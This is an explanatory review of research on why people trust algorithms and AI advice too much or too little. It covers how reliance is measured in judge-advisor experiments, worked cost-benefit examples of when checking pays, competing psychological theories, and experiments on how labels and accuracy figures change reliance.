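# What makes people trust an algorithm too much or too little

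## What trust, reliance and overreliance mean, and how they are measured

An algorithm is a procedure that turns information into an answer, such as a route, diagnosis, forecast or risk score. Some algorithms act by themselves, but many only give advice, and a person decides what to do with it. Engineers who studied automation were already asking in the early 1990s how trust and self-confidence affect that decision. Most recent research addresses the same question for advice from artificial intelligence (AI).

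The decision can go wrong in two ways. One driver follows her navigation app down a flooded lane that she would have avoided on her own. Another, sure that he knows the town, ignores the app's detour and sits in a traffic jam for forty minutes. Professionals also make the first kind of mistake. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites lawyers who filed a court brief with six references to cases made up by a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The second kind gets less attention. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 reported a measure of following bad advice and only 8 reported a measure of rejecting good advice.

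### Attitude and behaviour

Trust is an attitude. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) follow automation research in defining it as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, for instance by asking people how much they agree that "the AI is trustworthy".

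Reliance is what a person does with the output. Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. A customer who distrusts her bank adviser may still accept his proposal because it is the best option she has, and a customer who trusts the adviser may reject a particular proposal because she thinks it is a mistake. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect the choice, so *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

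Trust and reliance are loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, and so accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. That link is too weak for a questionnaire to replace observing what people do. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw explanations took up correct advice after a wrong first answer in 38.9 per cent of cases, against 29.6 per cent without explanations, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Yet the two groups' average trust was almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. In the same data, people with more trust accepted more good advice and more bad advice.

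Overtrust is more trust than the algorithm's performance warrants, and distrust is less. Calibration is the match between trust and performance. Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions, because someone who correctly believes that a system is right seven times in ten still has to work out which answers to reject.

### When reliance becomes overreliance

Most experiments define overreliance narrowly, as following an output that is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting an output that is right when one's own answer is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes the ideal, called appropriate reliance, as agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not, but notes that the literature has not defined the term well. Following an algorithm nearly all the time is not necessarily a mistake. If a system is right in 99 cases out of 100 and a person is right in 50,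 and she cannot tell which case the system gets wrong, she should follow it every time.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think the ideal leads to contradictions. An invented example shows the kind of problem they mean. An algorithm gives 100 answers, 90 of them correct, and a person rejects five of the correct ones and accepts the rest. She ends up with 85 right. Ten of her fifteen errors came from accepting wrong advice, so counted case by case, her main problem is overreliance. But she would have got 90 right by always following the algorithm, which suggests that she relied on it too little.

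One approach is to define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the algorithm's answer when it differs from their own. Researchers then compare this probability with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. A person over-relies if their probability is higher than the ideal and under-relies if it is lower. A single bad outcome is therefore not enough to show that someone relied too much or too little.

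Whether people relied on an algorithm sensibly depends largely on whether they could have detected its errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which show no pattern, from systematic ones, which a knowledgeable person can learn to recognise. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the algorithm if it is better than the person on average, and never if it is worse. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are recognisable. The case-by-case definition is still the common one, and it can be used to describe what happened, but not to judge whether the person acted sensibly.

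### Four features that come bundled

Stated competence is what people are told about an algorithm's ability before or while they use it, such as an accuracy figure, a label or a confidence score beside each answer. Reliability is how often and how consistently the algorithm is right in use. An explanation is information about why the algorithm gave an output or how it works. The remaining feature is where the algorithm's behaviour comes from. A fixed-rule system follows rules that people wrote and that do not change with experience, while a learning system derives its behaviour from data and may or may not keep changing during use.

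A system's overall accuracy can differ widely from its accuracy on the cases people see, as it did in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, a type of classifier that learns from labelled examples. The classifier was right on 86 per cent of reviews, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews in the experiment so that its advice was wrong on half of them. They gave participants no accuracy figure and no feedback on those reviews, so participants could not easily tell how reliable the advice was.

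Experimenters can separately vary whether an algorithm follows fixed rules, how transparent it is and how familiar its mistakes are, but in ordinary life these features occur together. For example, a bank checklist might add points for income and subtract points for missed payments. A clerk can read all of it aloud, which no clerk could do with a model trained on thousands of past loans, though that model may well predict defaults more accurately. If the clerk prefers the checklist, any of the three features could be the reason, and the preference alone does not show which.

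### The judge-advisor experiment

Researchers usually measure reliance with a task that psychologists developed to study advice between people. A participant, the "judge", first answers a question alone. The judge then sees an answer from an advisor, which may be a person, a group or an algorithm, and gives a second answer, which may repeat the first. To test the effect of a feature such as the advisor's stated competence, researchers randomly assign participants to versions of the task that differ only in that feature, and compare how much people change their answers.

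Where the answers are numbers, the most common measure is weight of advice, which *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study with evidence from a game show, gives as:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first guesses 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 50. The judge has moved 10 of the 20 points between the first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A judge who stays at 40 scores 0, and one who moves to 60 scores 1. Scores can fall outside that range, as when a final answer of 65 overshoots the advice and gives 1.25. If the advice equals the first guess, the denominator is zero and the weight of advice is undefined.

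Himmelstein (2022) separates three responses that an average weight of advice combines: declining the advice, adopting it outright, and compromising. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or that half the group ignored it and the other half copied it. This distinction affects how to interpret the finding by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, that people adhere more to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In Himmelstein's model, that effect comes from the quick initial choice among the three responses, not from more careful averaging afterwards. Weight of advice also doesn't measure the quality of the advice, so moving halfway towards a terrible estimate still scores 0.5.

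When people must choose between distinct answers, such as whether a review is fake or genuine or whether to grant a loan, researchers often report the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the algorithm's. This share is high whenever people would have given the same answers without the algorithm. The switch fraction avoids that problem. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses it to mean the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the algorithm's answer. It is a fair measure of how much people rely on the algorithm, but as Raees and Papangelis point out, it does not show whether they were right to rely on it.

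### Telling good advice from bad

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two fractions. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person adopted the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer. Both leave out every case where the first answer and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that in those cases nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

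The invented figures below show why two fractions measure reliance better than one. Two groups face the same 100 yes-or-no decisions, and in every one the algorithm disagrees with their first answer. The algorithm is right in 60 of them and the first answer in 40.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice (of 60) | 45 | 30 |
| Switched to wrong advice (of 40) | 5 | 20 |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 50% |
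| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 87.5% | 50% |
| Correct final answers | 80 | 50 |

Both groups switch to the algorithm's answer 50 times. Group A finishes with 80 correct answers, more than it would get by always following the algorithm (60) or never following it (40). Group B switches just as readily to wrong advice as to right advice and finishes with 50, fewer than if it had always followed the algorithm.

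Guo and colleagues give a formula for the difference. Let R be the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information, Rᵐ the score of that decision-maker when forced to follow the algorithm exactly as often as the participants did, and B the participants' own score. Then R − Rᵐ is the loss from relying too much or too little overall, and Rᵐ − B is discrimination loss, the loss from following the algorithm on the wrong occasions. They divide both losses by the most that combining human and AI could add to the score of the better of the two alone. Groups A and B rely equally often, so if they had the same information, Rᵐ is the same for both and the whole difference of 30 answers is discrimination loss.

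Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the range of accuracy possible when people see the advice at once, without first giving their own answer. In a two-option task, if an algorithm is right 70 per cent of the time and a person follows it 70 per cent of the time, the person's final accuracy can lie anywhere between 40 and 100 per cent. If the person cannot tell good advice from bad, their expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. The more often such a person follows the advice, the higher their expected accuracy, up to the algorithm's own 70 per cent.

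Real results also split this way. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Even a modest overall improvement doesn't always mean that people reject wrong advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent of the time) as without them (40.0 per cent).

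These measures require people to give a first answer, which changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may cling to an answer they have already given, and that this could explain why their participants took up so little correct advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review nonetheless used such a design at least in part. Studies also define overreliance differently. Ten of them follow an approach that counts it as overreliance when a person gives a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer as advice and keeps it. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who leave such cases out, so two papers can report quite different levels of overreliance for identical behaviour.

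These measures also require a correct answer to score against. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a chatbot's reply may be partly right, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. Measures built for yes-or-no classification are hard to apply in either case.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to work out what follows from stated assumptions, as Schoeffer and colleagues did to get their range of 40 to 100 per cent. They can also use it to identify a bad measure before anyone collects data with it, but theory cannot establish how people actually behave.

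Controlled experiments use random assignment, which lets researchers attribute a difference in reliance to the one feature they varied. No other method does this as cleanly, but the results may not apply outside the experiment. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants, mostly online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI, with answers that the researchers had scripted or staged. How people respond to a staged adviser in a low-stakes task may be a poor guide to how a doctor responds to a working system.

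Surveys and scenario studies can cover people and situations that are hard to include in experiments, and they record attitudes and intentions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial decisions, measures "intended reliance", people's stated willingness to rely on a system for later tasks, and distinguishes it from accepting actual recommendations. This distinction matters because the correlation between attitude and behaviour is only around 0.4.

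Field studies observe people who use an algorithm at work, with real consequences and often over months. They come closest to the question that employers and regulators care about, but they lack most experimental controls. The four features occur together, people seldom record what they would have decided without the advice, and the correct answer may become known late or never. If a bank turns down an applicant on an algorithm's advice, nobody finds out whether that applicant would have repaid the loan.

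## Theories of why people follow or reject an algorithm

Theories of reliance try to explain how much people rely on an algorithm. A loan officer who reworks every answer it gives her might as well not have it, but if she reworks none, she accepts all its mistakes. As a starting point, a short calculation with invented figures can show what someone with clear aims and accurate beliefs would do.

### When checking pays

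Suppose a correct decision is worth V and a wrong one is worth nothing. The officer believes that the algorithm is right with probability r. She can accept its answer, or she can check it, which costs her c in time, effort or money and leads to a correct decision with probability q. Accepting is worth rV on average and checking is worth qV − c, so checking pays when

(q − r)V > c

Suppose a correct answer is worth $10 (V) to a user, the algorithm is right 80% of the time (r), and checking its answer raises that to 92% (q) at a cost of $0.90 (c). Checking gains her 0.12 × $10, or $1.20, which is $0.30 more than it costs. If a check takes longer and catches fewer mistakes, so that q is 0.86 and c is $1.50, the gain is only $0.60. She then does better to accept the answer without checking, even though she knows that one answer in five is wrong.

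On this account, overtrust and distrust are both mistaken beliefs about r, and both lose money. Someone who believes that r is 0.95 thinks checking the first kind of case would make her decisions worse, so she never does it and loses 30 cents per decision. A smaller overestimate would lose her just as much, because any belief above 0.83 is enough to stop her checking. Someone who believes that r is 0.60 checks even the harder case, expecting to gain $2.60, and loses 90 cents each time.

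Accepting the algorithm's answer isn't always the better choice on harder cases, because the algorithm may do worse on them too. If r drops to 0.65 on the harder case while q stays at 0.86, a check gains $2.10 and is worth its cost again. So whether to check depends on whether difficulty reduces the algorithm's accuracy more than the checker's.

Time and budgets also limit how many cases people can check. Suppose the officer has 100 cases and can check only 20. Sixty are hard cases like the one above, 30 are ordinary, and 10 are hard cases with $50 at stake. The algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time on all three kinds.

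| Kind of case | Number | Gain from a check | Cost of a check | Net gain | Checks it should get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, $50 at stake | 10 | $3.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 | 10 |
| Ordinary, $10 at stake | 30 | $1.20 | $0.90 | $0.30 | 10 |
| Hard, $10 at stake | 60 | $0.60 | $1.50 | −$0.90 | 0 |

With no limit on checks, she would check 40 cases and come out $24 ahead. With only 20 checks, she would gain at most $18, by checking all ten high-stakes cases and ten ordinary ones. If she picked the 20 at random, she would lose $6 on average, so which cases she picks matters a great deal when she can check only a few.

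Because of the limit, she now accepts 80 answers unchecked instead of 60. She can expect 2.4 more wrong decisions among the 20 ordinary cases that she would otherwise have checked. Her overreliance has gone up if each case is counted separately, but she could not have used her 20 checks better. She still meets the standard that *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, calls strategy-graded reliance, which judges reliance by what a person could expect beforehand. Following an algorithm more under pressure can therefore be sensible, and wasting scarce checks on the wrong cases would be better evidence of poor judgement.

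### What an explanation can change

An explanation can change this calculation by letting a person see quickly whether the answer is right, which makes checking cheaper or more accurate. If it cuts the cost of checking the hard $10 case from $1.50 to $0.40, the 60-cent gain becomes worth having.

An explanation can also raise a person's belief about r without helping her find errors. Suppose a fluent paragraph lifts the officer's belief from 0.80 to 0.90 on an ordinary case in this way. She now expects a check to gain only 20 cents, so she stops checking and loses 30 cents per decision. Such persuasion would help someone who started with too low an opinion of the algorithm, but it doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong answers. Experimenters can tell the two effects apart by measuring separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. Easier checking should lead people to accept more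 of the right advice and less of the wrong, while persuasion should lead them to accept more of both.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They judge improvement by complementary performance, which means that a person and an algorithm together do better than either would alone. In their main example, an algorithm claims that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can check the claim only by solving the maze. If the algorithm draws the route, anyone can trace it in seconds. Even a drawing of 90 per cent of the route might save enough effort to be useful. Earlier experiments also used mazes, testing the cost-and-benefit account by varying how hard and how rewarding the task was.

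The kind of explanation matters less than whether it shows that the algorithm's answer is right or wrong. Highlighting the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm shows where he was born. Highlighting a reviewer's praise for a film's special effects does not show whether he liked the film, since he may go on to call it terrible. Most explanations in this research are like the film example, in that they only indicate which features influenced the algorithm. An algorithm can reach a wrong answer for reasons that look credible, or a right answer for reasons that look silly, in which case a careful reader may reject good advice. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider it fairly unimportant whether an explanation truthfully describes how the algorithm works.

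Even in a maze, a person can't always verify an algorithm's answer. If the algorithm draws a route that runs through a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect a route to one of them to help little and the shortest routes to all three to help a lot. Nobody can verify a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, because part of the outcome depends on things that neither the algorithm nor its user has information about.

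Even a poor algorithm can be useful if people can check its answers easily and with certainty. In one example, an image classifier is right only 10 per cent of the time, but people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time alone can accept the classifier's correct answers and judge the remaining images herself, which raises her accuracy to 82 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

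As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. In five of them, the explanation allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that the person and the algorithm together did better than either alone. Of the 24 in which the explanation did not allow verification, 21 showed no complementary performance. In the other three, the team did beat both partners, but so did people who saw only the algorithm's answers and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves, after they had been published. Complementary performance is also a demanding test, and an explanation can improve a person's decisions without meeting it.

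### Trust that follows performance

The benchmark takes the believed r as given, while the psychological theories are mostly about where that belief comes from and why it may be wrong.

The oldest explanation for why people reject algorithms is hostility towards them. Logg and colleagues recount that experts in the 1950s hesitated to believe a simple statistical formula could outperform their own judgement. Stories about this reaction became received wisdom, which researchers tested only decades later. Their results did not always support it.

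John Lee and Katrina See gave a less dismissive account in 2004, drawing on research into automation. They argued that trust guides how much people rely on a system too complex to understand fully, and that people rely on it too much or too little when their trust doesn't match its capability. People with well-calibrated trust have roughly the right value of r. If Lee and See are right, reliance will rise and fall with the reliability people observe, and what people are told about a system's competence will matter most before they have used it themselves.

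Some people seem able to judge how much to rely on an algorithm. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) reviews experiments in which participants could repeatedly accept or reject an algorithm's advice. In one line of work, participants adjusted their reliance based on their own confidence, the algorithm's stated confidence and its overall performance, and came close to the best possible strategy. They can do this even without being told which answers were correct, by judging the algorithm on questions where they are sure of the answer themselves.

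With that method, trust is hardest to calibrate in the cases where people most want advice, because they can't grade the algorithm's answers themselves. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone is sure of her own answer in 40 cases out of 100, mostly easy ones, and the algorithm is right in 38 of them. In the other 60, it is right 42 times. Its true accuracy is 80 per cent, but she would estimate 95 per cent from the cases she can grade, and it is right only 70 per cent of the time in the cases where she needs help. Her method is reasonable, but it leads her to act like the person in the benchmark who never checks.

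### The expectation that machines are nearly perfect

In 2002, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so its errors stand out. Logg and colleagues cite this work for the finding that people relied more on human judgement after seeing an algorithm err. The theory predicts heavy reliance at first and a sharp fall after a visible mistake. There is some evidence for the first part of this prediction. Steyvers and Kumar describe a study of trivia questions in which people generally expected AI to outperform other humans, though that is a weaker expectation than near-perfection.

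A sharp fall in trust after one error can be rational if the user expected the algorithm to be nearly perfect. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her new tool is good, meaning right 99 times in 100, and a 10 per cent chance that it is a dud, right only 60 times in 100. Its first answer is wrong. Because a good tool would rarely make a mistake, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, lowers the chance that the tool is good from 90 per cent to 18. Her estimate of its accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 67. If she had expected a good tool to be right only 80 times in 100, the same mistake would have lowered her estimate from 78 per cent to 76. On this account, advertising an algorithm as near-perfect makes users lose more trust when it first makes an error.

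The psychologist Hillel Einhorn held almost the opposite view. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) summarises his idea that people assume algorithms will err but believe humans are capable of perfection. Both theories can explain why people abandon an algorithm after a mistake, but they differ on how people view it beforehand and on the effect of disclosing its error rate. If Dzindolet and colleagues are right, telling people at the outset that an algorithm errs one time in five should make them less likely to abandon it after a mistake, whereas if Einhorn is right, the same warning gives them a reason to prefer a human from the start.

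### The wish to be exactly right

Both of those theories are about beliefs. Berkeley Dietvorst, who helped introduce the term "algorithm aversion" (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2014), later proposed that much of the problem lies in what people want. The central claim of *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020), which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, is that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12. People therefore favour whichever forecaster seems most likely to be almost exactly right, even if it does worse on average.

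People can prefer a human forecaster to an algorithm with a smaller average error if their sensitivity to error diminishes as errors grow. Suppose an error of size e causes displeasure equal to e raised to the power α, where α below 1 means diminishing sensitivity. An algorithm is always off by 4, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half, so her average error is 5. With α = 1, the average displeasure is 4 for the algorithm and 5 for the human, so people choose the algorithm. With α = 0.5, it is √4, or 2, for the algorithm and half of √10, or about 1.6, for the human, so people choose the human.

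*What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Chicago Booth, where Dietvorst works, describes several of the experiments. When two forecasting models performed equally well on average, participants preferred the one more likely to give a perfect or near-perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to be far off. They would also pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same expected earnings.

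Another experiment varied how unpredictable the outcome was and let people choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy but, like any forecaster, was exactly right less often as randomness increased. Participants switched towards their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own were more likely to be perfect. If this holds generally, better technology won't persuade people to use algorithms in fields such as investing, where even the best possible algorithm will often be wrong.

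*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies that tested which predictions people prefer. In one, 250 online workers saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had, then predicted the number for the next flower. The average was 3.2, the median 4 and the most common number 5. Sixty-eight per cent answered within half a petal of 5. Predicting 5 gives the best chance of being exactly right but a larger average error than predicting 4. Confusion is unlikely to explain their answers, because in two similar studies people who were better with numbers were more likely to predict the most common outcome. In another variant, participants chose among three models' predictions, and 61 per cent chose the model that predicted the most common number.

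The strength of the preference depends on the task. Participants rated how happy they would be with predictions of varying accuracy on a nine-point scale. For the flowers, going from a perfect prediction to an error of one lowered the rating by 2.3 points, and each later step lowered it by less than one point. When they rated how someone else would feel about a bet on a die, the first step lowered the rating by 5.25 points and each later step by at most 0.2. That reaction is sensible in a game of dice, because a near miss pays nothing.

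The theory works best for numerical forecasts. A yes-or-no decision is either right or wrong, so someone who wants to be exactly right as often as possible should pick whichever source is right more often. Dietvorst's favourite example, given in a video for Chicago Booth, is a card that blackjack players can buy that lists the best move for every hand. Many players give up on it because they still lose about as many hands as they win. The example doesn't quite fit the theory, because a hand has no near misses and the card still gives players their best odds. Players who abandon it must also believe that they can do better, or hold it to a target that no method can reach.

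Some evidence suggests that people judge an algorithm against a performance target. In a study that Chicago Booth reports, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. They compared the algorithm with their goal, when the useful comparison was with the human forecasts.

Dietvorst gives more weight to people's assumptions when they have never tried an algorithm. People tend to expect algorithms to do well on problems that look mathematical, and badly on moral choices or on predicting what someone will find funny. Scenario studies have led to a related explanation, in which people consider how capable an algorithm is and how well it can take account of them as individuals.

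### Learning from only some outcomes

People often see only part of an algorithm's record, though all these theories assume they can see how well it has done. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a decision-maker who supervises a machine, such as a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The doctor has her own opinion of each patient and also sees the machine's recommendation, but she is unsure whether the machine is better than she is. She learns whether the patient had the disease, and updates her belief about the machine, only if she orders the biopsy.

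The following invented figures show why this matters. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The better of two machines detects 90 per cent of diseased patients and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy ones. The worse machine detects 80 per cent and raises a false alarm for 20 per cent. The doctor has the better machine but doesn't know it. After each result she sees, she multiplies her odds that it is the better one by some factor.

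| Machine's recommendation | Patient | Number | Effect on the odds | Does she see the result if she follows the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Diseased | 90 | × 1.125 | Yes |
| Biopsy | Healthy | 90 | × 0.5 | Yes |
| No biopsy | Healthy | 810 | × 1.125 | No |
| No biopsy | Diseased | 10 | × 0.5 | No |

All 1,000 cases together would strongly favour the better machine, mostly because of its 810 correct all-clears, which she never sees. Of the 180 results she does see, half are hits and half are false alarms. Each false alarm lowers her opinion of the machine much more than a hit raises it, so she thinks less of a good machine as she follows it.

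Once her opinion of the machine has sunk far enough, she goes back to her own judgement. She orders a biopsy when she herself suspects disease, even if the machine advises against one, and each result shows whether the machine was right. Because the machine is better than she is, these results raise her opinion of it. She starts following it again, and her opinion sinks again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle goes on forever when cases needing action are rare enough, which with the figures above means below about 40 per cent of patients.

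The opposite failure can happen when cases needing action are common. If 70 per cent of patients have the disease, even the worse machine produces 56 hits and only six false alarms per 100 patients, and a doctor who follows it will tend to form a higher and higher opinion of it. Depending on chance, she may become certain that it is the better machine or discover that it is the worse one. Making the doctor more mistrustful, by giving extra weight to her own opinion, does not rule out either failure.

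ESMT Berlin, the business school where both authors work, said the result shows that people can keep overriding an algorithm without being averse to it. The model proves that this is possible, but not how common it is. It also assumes that decision-makers never learn anything from cases where they take no action, whereas in medicine a missed disease often comes to light later. Where the assumption holds, a hospital could fix much of the problem by following up a random sample of the patients the machine cleared.

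The checking benchmark is also incomplete when feedback is selective, because it counts only what a check does for the current decision. The person who believed that r was 0.95 never checked, so she couldn't find out that it was 0.80. In twenty checks, she would have found about four errors instead of the one she expected. Early checks on a new algorithm can be worth making for what they reveal about r, even when each one seems to lose money.

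### Where the predictions differ

The theories' predictions differ most clearly on hard cases. If hard cases are also harder to check, the benchmark implies that people should follow an algorithm more on them. Dietvorst and Bharti predict that people will follow it less when the outcome is unpredictable, which is one kind of difficulty. The only direct prediction about systems that learn is a conjecture by Dietvorst, reported by Chicago Booth and untested when he made it. He suggested that a system that improves with data might seem more likely to become near-perfect than an unchanging one, even if their records so far were identical. Most other entries in the table are inferences from each theory's assumptions, and a dash means that the theory gives no clear prediction.

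| | Costs and benefits of checking | Calibrated trust | Near-perfection expectation | Wish to be exactly right | Selective feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated competence | Higher claims reduce checking | Sets trust at first, then experience takes over | Higher claims make the first error more damaging | Helps if it promises frequent exact answers | Can have lasting effects, because first beliefs shape which outcomes people see |
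| Reliability | Higher reliability leaves less to gain from checking | Reliance rises and falls with it | A visible error causes a sharp drop | Exact hits count for more than a low average error | People may never learn it |
| Explanation | Helps if it makes checking cheaper or more accurate | Helps if it shows where the algorithm fails | Helps if it makes errors less surprising | Helps if it makes exact answers seem likelier | — |
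| Fixed rules or learning | Readable rules are cheaper to check | Past experience is a poorer guide to a changing system | — | A learning system may seem likelier to become near-perfect | A changing system is harder still to learn about |
| Difficulty | More following if it hurts the checker more than the algorithm | Trust earned on easy cases carries over to hard ones | — | Less following where outcomes are unpredictable | Depends on how often cases need action |
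| Short time | More following, with checks saved for the cases that gain most | People fall back on the trust they already have | — | — | Fewer follow-ups, so wrong beliefs last longer |

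## Experiments on what people are told about an algorithm's competence

Experiments on stated competence give all participants identical advice but vary how they describe the algorithm. The description may be as brief as the word "algorithm" or a note that the system learns from data.

An overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish an algorithm's right answers from its wrong ones, so learning it can improve a person's decisions on average while also increasing overreliance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person disagrees with an algorithm on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the algorithm is right on 70 of them. She follows it 40 times when she knows nothing about its accuracy, and 70 times after she learns the true figure. If she can't tell which answers are wrong, her expected number of correct answers rises from 46 to 58. But her overreliance, counted case by case, also rises, because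 she can expect to follow wrong advice 21 times instead of 12.

### Identical advice with two labels

In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Some read that the advice was the average of earlier participants' guesses, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. Later experiments used the same method with other tasks.

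| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, algorithm label | Weight of advice, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's chart position of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much a stranger would like a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The same photograph, university participants | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Labeling advice as algorithmic increased the weight people gave it by between 0.12 and 0.16 each time, even when the question was whom someone would find attractive. In the first experiment, the label also made people more confident that they were within ten pounds of the correct answer. Their estimate of that chance rose by 8.6 percentage points after "algorithmic" advice and by 4.5 after "human" advice. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, the researchers on average expected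 people to give more weight to advice labeled as human.

People can prefer advice labelled as algorithmic and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, with 671 participants, the human advice was the estimate of one person picked at random from 314, and the algorithmic advice was the average of all 314 estimates. The best policy is to move about halfway towards the one person's estimate and all the way to the average. Participants moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. They showed algorithm appreciation, but they fell 66 percentage points short of the best weight for the algorithm's advice, compared with 26 for the person's.

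None of these participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake, which in Dietvorst's experiments made people less willing to choose it.

### When the alternative is oneself or an expert

People are less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgement. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to rank a US state by its number of departing airline passengers, and to choose beforehand whose estimate would determine their bonus. Eighty-eight per cent chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people were more confident in their own estimates than in a stranger's. The instructions also praised the algorithm as "a sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts", so fewer people might have chosen it if the description had been plainer.

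Expertise reduced the effect further. Seventy US national security professionals and 301 online workers guessed the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online workers gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice of either kind, and their forecasts after algorithmic advice were less accurate than the online workers'. The accuracy result is fragile because it rests on only three forecasts. The professionals were also older and almost all men, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

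In most of these experiments the human adviser was an ordinary participant. Describing the human as an expert may reverse the preference. Logg and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's. They also cite a 1998 study by Dijkstra and colleagues in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when it was attributed to an "expert system" than when the same argument was attributed to a "human". Perhaps people favour whichever source sounds more expert. However, surgery and logic problems differ in many other ways, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of the label from that of the task. Preferring the doctor is also not necessarily a mistake, because it is hard to say how much weight a single doctor's advice deserves.

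### Accuracy figures before and after experience

An accuracy figure tells people how good an algorithm's advice is, which they would have to guess from a label such as "algorithm". *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether such a figure still matters once people have seen the algorithm at work. The 1,994 participants read about real speed dates and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some read that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent, and others got no figure. The researchers had built four models with those accuracies and picked 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions, so every figure was true and all participants saw the same advice.

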